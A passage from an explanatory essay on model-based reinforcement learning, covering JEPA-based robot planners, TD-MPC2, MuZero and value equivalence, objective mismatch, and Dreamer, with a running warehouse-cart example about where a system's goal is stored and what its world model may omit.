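| Carry a box | 75% | 70% | 70% | – |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

With so few trials, differences of five or ten points mean little, but the gap on picking and placing is too large to attribute to chance. Octo had also trained on over a million recorded robot trajectories before the team adapted it to Droid, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC used about 23,000.

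V-JEPA 2-AC also planned faster than Cosmos. It took 16 seconds to choose each action on one graphics processor, testing 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. Cosmos took 4 minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, so one pick-and-place attempt would have lasted over an hour. A tabletop arm can stay still for 16 seconds between actions, but that delay is far too long for a walking robot.

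The planner looked just one step ahead in the timed comparison. For picking and placing, a longer task, the team divided the work into parts by supplying three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The system worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. The predictor has to infer from the image which way the arm's commands point, so the team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

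The system relies on replanning because a single planned movement can fall short. In one test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres to one side, but the best-scoring movement was only about 5 centimetres. Several such movements in sequence still bring the arm to its target, and in three reaching tests it ended within 4 centimetres of the target.

### Larger successors

The best-documented successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), gives the planner one picture of the final state and no intermediate photographs. Zholus and colleagues trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours with matching actions. On a real Franka arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at pick-and-place. V-JEPA 2-AC did much better at pick-and-place, but it had intermediate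 photographs to follow. For comparison, Zholus and colleagues also tested $\pi_{0.5}$, a policy that takes written instructions. It succeeded in 53% of attempts at pick-and-place, 5% at grasping and none at lifting, possibly because the word "lift" is rare in its training data.

Their main result concerns the predictor alone. They measured its error over nine predicted steps and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of training compute $C$:

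$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

Here $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants (this $\gamma$ is not the discount factor). A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to within about 0.0006 on real-robot data, where $E$ is about 0.2. Models with lower prediction error also tended to plan better, so a developer can partly forecast the whole system's capability from prediction error, which can be measured without testing the system on a task.

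The link weakened when the arm had to reach around an obstacle. Some small models trained on two-step rollouts outperformed larger ones. After Zholus and colleagues lengthened the training rollouts to ten steps and added sharper images, performance rose steadily with compute, though with models below 300 million parameters the arm still got stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle. No model could push an object towards a target until training compute reached about $10^{22}$ operations. Planning is still slow. The 8-billion-parameter model takes several seconds to produce a plan, even when the work is split across several processors.

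Two other systems from October 2026 also beat planners built on V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of Meta's video model. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene as separate objects, reached 86.1% success across four families of arm tasks, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, because both systems used the same search settings, controller and goals. The planner grasped and lifted an object in 43 of 50 scenes when it used features that capture contact between hand and object, compared with 27 when it used V-JEPA 2.1. The whole gain therefore came from the world model, which has no goals of its own.

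### Where the objective is

In V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA, the objective is the distance to the goal picture, and it takes up one line of the planner. The predictor never receives the picture as an input, and its training did not depend on any goal for the arm. The same weights therefore still work when the goal photograph changes from a cup on a shelf to a cup in the sink.

The rolling cart works the same way. If its mark moves from 2.5 metres to 1 metre, the six predicted rolls in the first round do not change. But the best two speeds are now 1.2 and 1.6, so the planner's mean moves to 1.4 instead of 2.0.

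Engineers can put limits in the planner too. Zholus and colleagues limit each proposed movement of the real arm's gripper to 5 centimetres per step before running the predictor on it, so the planner can't choose a longer step, however good the predicted result would be. Hansen and colleagues changed the planning objective of a trained TD-MPC2 system, without retraining it, by subtracting a penalty from the scores of plans on which its several value estimates disagreed. A small penalty raised the average score over 80 tasks from 56.5 to 62.0, but one ten times larger lowered it to 44.1.

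The separation is exact if developers train the predictor only to match observations and the planner scores the predicted state with a fixed formula. V-JEPA 2-AC meets both conditions, but its formula compares learned features, so the encoder affects which states count as close to the goal picture. If a crack in a cup barely changes the features, a plan that cracks the cup will score almost as well as one that leaves it whole.

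When a planner's reward estimate is learned, part of its objective is stored in the network's weights. *Dream to Drive* (Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues, 2025) describes a vehicle planner whose network predicts both the next traffic situation and a reward. The reward is higher the closer the car stays to a human driver's recorded behavior. To make the car drive differently, an engineer would have to replace or retrain the reward output but could keep the traffic predictions.

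Value estimates cause more trouble, because they go out of date when the reward changes. Suppose the warehouse closes the cart's dock and the designers award the 10 points for reaching another dock, four steps in the opposite direction. They can edit the reward formula in a minute, but $Q$ still gives 8.9 for a position one step short of the old dock. A three-step plan toward the old dock therefore still scores 5.9, and the planner sends the cart the wrong way until someone retrains $Q$.

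In TD-MPC2, the reward also shapes the predictor. Hansen and colleagues train the encoder, the predictor, $R$ and $Q$ together to minimize the sum of the errors in predicting the next internal state, the reward and the value. The encoder produces the target for the first error, and nothing has to reconstruct the original observation. An encoder could therefore discard everything irrelevant to reward and still do well on all three. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that rewards, tasks and search targets largely determine what such models preserve. In the 80-task version of TD-MPC2, every component also receives a code for the current task, so even the next-state prediction can depend on the task. To adapt a trained system to new tasks, Hansen and colleagues retrained all of it on each one. This took less experience than training from scratch, but V-JEPA 2-AC needed only a new photograph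 for each new task.

TD-MPC2's predictor is still trained only to estimate rewards accurately. The policy that suggests actions to the planner, however, is trained to maximize predicted value. If that training could also adjust the predictor, it could easily raise the predicted value by making the predictions more optimistic. Hansen and colleagues prevent this by updating only the policy's own weights when they train the policy.

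## Models trained for the search that uses them: MuZero and value equivalence

In TD-MPC2, the reward influences what the predictor keeps, but the predictor still learns to match the next internal state. DeepMind's MuZero drops that requirement and trains its predictor only on the numbers that a search needs, so it is doubtful that the result is a neutral model of the world.

### How MuZero works

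MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, but its search used a simulator with the rules built in. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a network that has three parts:

- The representation function $h$ turns past observations into a hidden state $s^0$.
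- The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and outputs a value $v$ and a policy $p$, which is a probability for each action.

The hidden state doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the board. In the paper's words, the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". MuZero receives the list of legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the search, it has no access to the rules, so it can continue searching past the end of a game.

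MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of predicted states one node at a time. Each pass, called a simulation, starts at the current state and follows the tree to an untried action. It then calls $g$ and $f$ once, adds the new state to the tree, and calculates the path's return, which is the sum of the predicted rewards along the path and the value $v$ at its end. Finally, it updates the average return $Q$ of every action on the path.

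At each node, the search takes the action with the highest score under this rule:

$$\bar Q(s,a)+P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1+\log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

$\bar Q$ is the average return rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $P$ is the prior, the probability that the policy $p$ gives the action, and $N$ is the number of times the search has taken the action. The first term favours actions with high average returns, and the second favours actions with a high prior and few visits. With $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$, the large bracket stays close to 1.25 in a small search.

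### A search of five simulations

Suppose MuZero controls the warehouse cart, and the designers have just added the penalty of 50 for failing to arrive. MuZero rescales returns by the lowest and highest values in its tree, but for simplicity we divide every reward by 10. The wet route is then worth 0.2 and the dry route 0.54. The reward predictions already account for the penalty, but the policy and part of the value estimate do not. The policy's prior is still 0.6 for the wet route and 0.4 for the dry one, and the estimated value one step along the wet route is 0.6 when it should be 0.3. The only choice is at the start, and the search gives untried actions a return of 0.

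| Simulation | Score, wet | Score, dry | Route taken | Return | Average, wet | Average, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | wet | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | wet | 0.20 | 0.35 | – |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.71 | dry | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.97 | dry | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.87 | dry | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The two routes tie at the first simulation, so the search picks the wet route, which has the higher prior. The simulation takes one step, with a reward of $-0.1$, and ends at the outdated value of 0.6, so its return is $-0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5$. The second simulation goes one step further and reaches the predicted reward of 0.3 for finishing the route, so its return is $-0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2$. This lowers the wet route's average, and the search switches to the dry route.

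After five simulations, the search has taken the wet route twice and the dry route three times. MuZero turns these counts into a search policy of 40% wet and 60% dry, the reverse of its prior, and samples its real action from this policy. A full search runs 50 simulations per move in Atari games and 800 in board games.

The dynamics function outputs one reward per action, and the predicted 0.3 is the average over trips. A cart that finishes the wet route gets 0.9 for the last step, and one that fails gets −5.1, so no real trip earns 0.3. The predictor in the earlier version of this example gave the one-in-ten failure rate, but MuZero has no output for it.

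### The training targets

MuZero stores its games and trains on short stretches of them. Starting from a real observation, it runs the dynamics function through the next $K$ actions that it actually took, with $K = 5$ in the original work, and adjusts all three functions together to reduce

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(E^{\text{reward}}_k+E^{\text{value}}_k+E^{\text{policy}}_k\big)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

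Each $E_k$ measures how far a prediction made $k$ steps ahead is from its target, and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The target for the reward is $u$, the reward MuZero actually received. The target for the value is $z$, the sum of the next several real rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows (in board games, the final result). The target for the policy is $\pi$, the search policy. After the search above, training therefore moves the prior towards 40% wet and 60% dry, so the next search starts from a better prior.

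This formula has no term that compares a predicted state with a real one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a model that stays correct about value even when it is wrong about observations.

### Results and successors

In 2019 MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without AlphaZero's knowledge of the rules. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041% of a human tester's. R2D2, the best earlier system, had no world model and scored 1,921%. A version of MuZero that reran its search on old games to get new training targets reached 731% with a hundredth of the experience. The learned model still worked well in Go when searches were a hundred times longer than those used in training. Extra search stopped helping in Atari at about 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate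 model.

Later versions removed several of MuZero's restrictions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists Sampled MuZero for continuous actions, Stochastic MuZero for games of chance such as backgammon, and MuZero Unplugged for learning from recorded data. EfficientZero added an error term for the gap between the predicted next hidden state and the one encoded from the next observation, which restored part of what MuZero had dropped. *MiniZero* (2023) describes another version, Gumbel MuZero, which learns more efficiently. Engineers have also used MuZero outside games, for example to control video compression.

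### Value equivalence

The theory behind such models came a year after MuZero. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman operator, which performs one step of lookahead. Given a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, it returns

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

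where $\pi$ chooses the action $a$ and the model supplies the reward and the next state $s'$. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if this calculation gives the same answer in both, for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. As the sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model is left. The attraction of keeping the sets small is that a network with limited capacity may be able to get all the relevant values exactly right when it could not learn the whole environment.

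Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax the condition. A model $\tilde m$ now only has to give each policy its true value:

$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi)=\{\tilde m : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \text{ for all } \pi\in\Pi\}$$

Many different models can satisfy this even when $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment. In one experiment with a simulated four-room environment, such a model let the agent move diagonally, which is impossible in the real environment, yet every policy had the same value in both.

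The guarantee covers only the reward that defined the values. Suppose the cart's wet route passes a packing table, and on one trip in five the cart runs over a worker's foot. The original reward function pays for arrival, charges for steps and doesn't mention feet. Here are two models of the wet route:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of arriving | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Steps | 2 | 2 |
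| Probability of injuring someone | 0.2 | 0 |
| Value under the original reward | 7 | 7 |
| Value with a cost of 50 per injury | −3 | 7 |

If the models agree about everything else, they give every policy the same value under the original reward, so both are properly value equivalent to the real warehouse. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that a properly value equivalent model can give arbitrary dynamics to any feature that doesn't affect value, and they give the background of an image as an example.

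When the designers learn of the injuries and add the penalty of 50, a planner using model A switches at once to the dry route, which is still worth 5.9, but one using model B keeps choosing the wet route. In the original cart example, changing the reward was enough to correct the behaviour because the predictions already contained the relevant fact. Model B would first need new training data, which here means more injuries. Wang and colleagues list the omission of safety-relevant facts and alternative outcomes as the characteristic risk of this family of models.

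A wider range of tasks makes such omissions harder. The stricter definition from 2020 separates models A and B if $\mathcal{V}$ includes a function that equals 1 after an injury and 0 otherwise. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. The result is reassuring for very general agents, but it doesn't apply to a cart that only delivers boxes to one dock.

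### Losing track of chance

A model trained for value can also fail to represent the spread of possible outcomes. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model that predicts a single outcome per action can still get one-step values right when the environment is random. If the model outputs random samples instead, the usual training loss contains an unwanted extra term equal to the variance of the predicted values.

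A trip along the wet route totals 8 if the cart arrives and −2 if it fails. The mean is 7 and the variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 10^2 = 9$, so a model that predicts the true split has a loss 9 higher than a model that predicts a certain 7. With the penalty of 50 for failure, the totals are 8 and −52 and the variance is 324, so the worse the failure, the more the loss favors a model that averages it away. Voelcker and colleagues show that developers can correct the loss by drawing at least two samples from the model and subtracting an estimate of the variance. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, also constructs cases where MuZero's loss fails in random environments, and others where it needs an exponential amount of data even though nothing is random.

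### What MuZero's model learns

Grimm and colleagues (2021) showed that reducing MuZero's loss reduces a bound on the value error for just one policy, the one MuZero is currently following. The guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for every deterministic policy, so this bound is not enough to extend the guarantee to MuZero.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how much this matters. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, and saved each network at several points in training. All three environments were deterministic. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the real environment gave.

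For the agents' own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to the 5 or 10 steps used in training. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data. He et al. then tested every sequence of 8 actions in the pole task and 4 actions in the other tasks. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward.

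They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, early models were badly wrong about the better policies that the agents learned later, and a search can't find a good plan if the model scores it low.

The last experiment removed the prior, so the search initially gave every action an equal chance. To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues also replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model. This search partly worked in the pole task and failed completely in the other two, although it could do well when given the true rules. With the prior restored, planning only modestly improved on the policy network alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks. The prior had kept the search close to actions the agent already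 took, where the model was most accurate.

An engineer worried about a system's behaviour will want to use its model to predict what would happen if the system acted differently, but these findings show that the model is least reliable for such predictions. The studies used small tasks and the plain MuZero loss, and He and colleagues caution against extending the conclusions to models with additional training targets.

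*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examines the hidden states of a MuZero agent trained to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The hidden states largely recovered the car's position and speed, although training did not require either. The space was warped, however, so that states of similar value lay close together. When the model predicted ahead without new observations, its hidden states drifted into a different region from those it encoded from real observations.

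MuZero plays well despite this, partly because its search averages many estimates. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found that errors in Go tended to cancel out, because the model overestimated some positions and underestimated others. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, searches of thousands of simulations lowered the score. Much of the benefit of search also comes from using it to train the policy network. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of MuZero on a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for the full system. A version that looked only one step ahead in training and acted without search scored 46.7%. Adding deeper search only to compute the training targets raised this to 68.5%.

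### Objective mismatch

A developer could avoid the omissions of value equivalence by training the predictor on observations alone, but accurate predictions do not guarantee good control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained to predict the next state, but planning requires it to rank actions correctly, and a model can get better at predicting states while getting worse at ranking actions.

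"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compares the accuracy of 1,000 models of the pole task and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot with the reward the PETS planner earned using each one. The planner tended to earn more with models that were more accurate on data from expert runs. Accuracy on data covering the whole range of states and actions showed no clear relationship with reward.

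In a second experiment, they took a model of the pole task with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on the validation data improved slightly. Ordinary training wouldn't look for such a model, but an accuracy score wouldn't rule it out. This is compatible with the scaling results for RoboJEPA, where lower prediction error usually went with better planning, because those results describe a tendency across models.

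To remedy this, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data near the best path known. This helped when data were scarce, but what the model learns well again depends on the task. That happens even without reweighting, because a planner pursuing reward collects most of its data on the way to its goal. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey the many other proposed remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

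### Shaped by reward without pursuing it

MuZero's reward and value outputs are still trained for accuracy, which is one of the senses in which a predictor can lack goals. A squared error penalizes a reward prediction that is 5 too high as much as one that is 5 too low, so training with it does not push the model towards optimistic forecasts. The policy output, by contrast, is trained to match actions that a search selected for their returns, and this training also changes the representation and dynamics functions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore calls MuZero a decision-making system and "not just a world model".

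Adding a minus sign reversed AIXI's goal without changing its world model. An engineer could reverse the sign of MuZero's predicted rewards just as easily, but its value estimates would still be based on the old policy, its prior would still favour the old actions, and its hidden states might lack information that the new goal depends on.

Defenders of the goal-free view can reply that a model can be shaped by reward without pursuing it. A road map for lorry drivers shows low bridges and leaves out footpaths because of its purpose, but drivers still choose the route themselves. Similarly, MuZero's dynamics function predicts both low and high rewards, and only the search selects for high ones. This account of where the optimization happens seems right for MuZero's predictions of reward and value, but not for its policy prior.

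The reply doesn't restore the safety benefit, however, because that benefit depended on what the predictions contained. Model B lacks the information that would let a person or a planner prevent the injury, even though it has no goal of injuring anyone.

Developers can also train MuZero's model to predict observations with little loss of performance. Hamrick and colleagues found that this made the model slightly more accurate but changed MuZero's behaviour little, and Guei and colleagues found no consistent loss of playing strength. But the reconstructed images in Guei and colleagues' experiments sometimes left out small objects, including the ball in Breakout, which is essential to the game.

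## Policies trained inside a learned model: Dreamer and its successors

Dreamer, a line of systems that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019, trains a policy inside a learned world model. Once trained, the policy outputs actions without a search, whereas MuZero searches before every move. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the best-known version. *Nature* published the work in April 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

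### How Dreamer learns

DreamerV3 consists of a world model, a policy called the actor, and a value function called the critic. Training repeats four steps:

1. The actor acts in the real environment, and the system stores the observations, actions and rewards.
2. The world model learns to predict the stored sequences.
3. Starting from stored moments, the world model and the actor together generate short imagined rollouts.
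4. The critic learns to estimate the returns of those rollouts, and the actor learns to choose actions that raise them.

The world model is a recurrent state-space model, a design that Dreamer inherited from PlaNet. Its state has two parts. The first, $h_t$, is a memory that the network computes from everything before. The second, $z_t$, is a random sample that stands for whatever the past did not settle:

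$$\begin{aligned} h_t &= f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) && \text{(memory)}\\ z_t &\sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) && \text{(encoder, given the observation } x_t)\\ \hat z_t &\sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) && \text{(dynamics predictor, without the observation)} \end{aligned}$$

From $h_t$ and $z_t$, three other networks output the reward, the probability that the episode continues, and a reconstruction of the observation. Training reduces their errors and the gap between the distributions $q$ and $p$. The encoder could close that gap simply by discarding anything hard to predict. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues give the encoder's part of the gap loss a tenth of the weight and stop penalizing the gap once it falls below about 1.44 bits.

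When the warehouse cart enters the wet route, the encoder can use the camera frame to detect whether the cart has slipped. $p$ must predict this without the frame, and if it is well trained, it samples a slip one time in ten. Dreamer's rollouts therefore contain about nine arrivals for every failure, and the decoder can convert each rollout into images. MuZero's dynamics function gave only a single average reward for that step.

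In imagination there are no observations, so the model draws each state from $p$. The rollouts last 16 steps, while the discount factor of 0.997 gives weight to rewards hundreds of steps away. The critic has to cover the difference. Its training target is

$$R_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\,\hat c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\big]$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $\hat c_t$ is 0 if the episode ends and 1 if it goes on, and $v_{t+1}$ is the critic's estimate for the next state. At the end of the rollout, the critic's estimate takes the place of $R$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on the rollout and how much on the critic.

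With the cart's original rewards, $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and an actor that always chooses the wet route, the correct values are 7 for the start and 8 for the middle of the route. The critic currently estimates them at 5 and 6. If the cart arrives in a rollout, the second step gives a reward of 9 and ends the episode, so the target for the start is $-1 + 0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 9 = 6.5$. If the cart fails, the second step gives a reward of $-1$ and the target is 1.5. Over nine arrivals and one failure, the targets average 6, so the critic's estimate for the start moves from 5 towards 6. It then moves towards 7 as the estimate for the middle improves.

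The actor then changes its weights to increase

$$\sum_t \left[\frac{R_t - v_t}{\max(1, S)}\,\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\,\mathrm{H}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big]\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, and $S$ is the spread of recent returns, which puts large and small rewards on one scale. The last term is a small bonus for randomness that keeps the actor exploring. An action becomes more likely if its return exceeded the critic's estimate and less likely if it fell short. In the example, each arrival counts for the wet route with a weight of 1.5, and each failure counts against it with a weight of 3.5. Over ten trips, the arrivals outweigh the failures. As in TD-MPC2, this update changes only the actor and does not affect the predictions.

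At run time, the encoder and memory estimate the current state, and the actor samples an action based on that state "without lookahead planning", in the paper's words. The agent still uses the world model's memory but doesn't need to predict future states with it.

### From Atari to Minecraft

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, reported the first agent to reach human-level scores on Atari by learning behaviour purely inside a separately trained world model. DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with one set of settings and beat MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation. Hafner and colleagues stopped different training signals from shaping the model's internal states and found that performance depended mainly on reconstructing observations, and much less on predicting reward and value. DreamerV3's predictor is therefore closer to a neutral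 model of the world than MuZero's.

DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, a video game in which a player must collect a sequence of 12 items to reach a diamond. Experienced people take about 20 minutes to do this. DreamerV3 learned from scratch, without recordings of human play, and every trained agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of game time. Each agent needed one graphics processor for nine days. An earlier OpenAI agent, VPT, needed human recordings and 720 processors for nine days.

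An agent that learns this way fails constantly in the real environment while it learns, which is acceptable in Minecraft but not on a factory floor. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore never touches the game during training. Its data are 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. Training has three phases:

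- A transformer (the type of network behind large language models) learns to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The whole model has 2 billion parameters.
- The team adds a code for the current task, and the network learns to imitate the players' actions and predict the task's reward.
- The team freezes the transformer and improves only two small output networks, for policy and value, by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

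In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in 0.7% and an iron pickaxe, a late step toward a diamond, in 29%. An imitation policy built on Google's Gemma 3 model made the pickaxe in 11%. The version of VPT trained on 270,000 hours of video without access to the game rarely got past making sticks. Dreamer 4's diamond rate is not comparable with DreamerV3's result, which counts agents that ever found a diamond in training, and DreamerV3's agents had an easier way of breaking blocks.

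The predictor was good enough for a person to play inside it, and a human player completed 14 of 16 tasks in the imagined game, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The predictor also needed few recorded actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it achieved 85% of the benefit of having them all on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another.

Two design choices keep the goal from biasing the predictions. The parts of the transformer that handle images and actions receive no input from the part that holds the task, so the task can affect the forecast only through the actions. The policy imitates recordings selected for success, but the predictor trains on an unselected sample. Training it mostly on successful recordings would make it forecast success too often, a problem Hafner and colleagues call "optimistic generations".

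The third phase updates the actor using only the sign of $R_t - v_t$, so that tasks with large rewards don't dominate the training. As a result, it can favour an action with a lower average return. With the failure penalty of 50, the cart's wet route returns 8 nine times in ten and −52 otherwise, an average of 2. Suppose another option returns 10 half the time and −2 half the time, an average of 4. The critic's estimate lies somewhere between 2 and 4. Nine in ten wet trips then count as better than expected, but only half the trips under the other option do, so the update pushes the actor towards the wet route. A further term penalizes the actor for departing from the imitation policy, which counters this push if the human drivers avoided the water.

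Dreamer 4 was still the latest version on Hafner's site at the end of November 2026, and Hafner now runs a robotics company, Embo. Other groups have continued the work. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) presents Dreamer-CDP, which predicts the next internal state instead of reconstructing the image and matches the standard Dreamer on Crafter, a simplified Minecraft. Noqta (2026) reports the July release of OpenDreamer, an open reproduction of Dreamer 4's training pipeline. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), robot policies adapt to new tasks in imagination, and a network provides the reward by classifying imagined states as solved or unsolved. A second world model, A2World, was too inaccurate to optimize a policy in, so the team did not train a reward model for it.

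### Strong agents with weak world models

A Dreamer agent can play well even if its world model predicts poorly. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained five agents that learn in imagination, froze their world models, and trained a new policy from scratch inside each. They then tested each agent's original and new policies in the real game of Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21.

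| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from one training run, but the pattern held more widely. For DreamerV3, the new policy did worse in 23 of 26 Atari games. When Lu and colleagues ran an outside policy inside the models, balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-air, whereas rollouts from the agents' own policies had looked consistent.

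One proposed explanation is that the original model only had to be accurate near the actor's current behaviour, because fresh data kept correcting it. Experiments that froze the models earlier in training supported this explanation for DreamerV3 and DIAMOND but not for Simulus. Like MuZero's model, a Dreamer agent's imagined rollouts are a poor guide to what would happen if the agent behaved differently. Part of the problem is that the ball covers very few pixels. Adding a penalty for drawing it incorrectly raised the scores of new policies by 6 to 12 points in four of the five models.

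### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, gives names to the two ways of using computation. A direct optimizer works out the best answer to each new situation when the situation arises. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to answers in advance, so that the cost of learning is spread over many cheap uses. If $J(s,a)$ is the predicted return of action $a$ in state $s$, the contrast is roughly

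$$a^* = \arg\max_a J(s,a) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[J(s, \pi_\theta(s))\big]$$

A planner solves the first problem at every decision, while training solves the second once, approximately, and produces the policy $\pi_\theta$ that runs on the robot. Millidge associates model-based systems with direct optimization and model-free systems with amortized optimization. Dreamer is an exception because it uses a model to train an amortized policy.

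Millidge argues that, with enough computing time, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour, and that its designers control only the reward function. An amortized agent repeats and generalizes behaviour that led to reward in training, so its behaviour in new situations should stay near its earlier behaviour, and sudden jumps in ability should be rarer. Its designers can influence it through the training data as well as the reward. Millidge concludes that amortized agents are "likely much safer overall", but is uncertain which kind advanced AI will resemble.

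The main objection is that training may build an inner search into the weights, giving the designers a direct optimizer without their knowing it. Millidge raises this possibility too, but thinks current networks make it hard, because a search needs repetition and branching, while a single pass through a network has a fixed length. Some of Millidge's readers replied that nobody knows what architecture a search requires. Dreamer offers some evidence for both sides. DreamerV3's memory carries information from one step to the next, though the team trains it for prediction. In Dreamer 4, reinforcement learning changes only two small output networks, which leaves little room for a new search, but the frozen transformer beneath them has learned to imitate people who plan.

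The second objection is that Millidge's argument works best when the data are fixed and contain little unsafe behaviour. A Dreamer actor generates its own data, 16 steps at a time, so any strategy that is rewarded inside the model can enter the training set, even if it is rewarded only because of the model's mistakes. Amortization alone doesn't keep such an actor near safe behaviour. Dreamer 4 does this more directly by penalizing departures from human play.

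Many systems combine amortized policies with direct search. In MuZero and TD-MPC2, an amortized policy suggests actions to the search. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine the two as well, but to rely mainly on amortization. Dreamer's world model remains available after training, so an engineer could attach a planner to it later.

### Where the goal is stored

V-JEPA 2-AC's goal is specified by a photograph and a formula in the planner, whereas a deployed Dreamer agent doesn't use a reward. During training, the reward function shaped the reward predictor, which shaped the critic, which in turn shaped the actor, whose weights now hold a set of behavioral tendencies.

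When the warehouse designers add the penalty of 50, a planner with an explicit reward formula changes routes at the next decision, but a Dreamer cart keeps driving through the water until it is retrained. The designers have to relabel its stored trips, retrain the reward predictor and critic, and then retrain the actor in the world model. They don't need data from new accidents, because the world model already produces the one-in-ten failures. But no number in the actor's weights corresponds to the penalty, so the designers can only find out whether the actor has learned to account for it by testing how the cart behaves.

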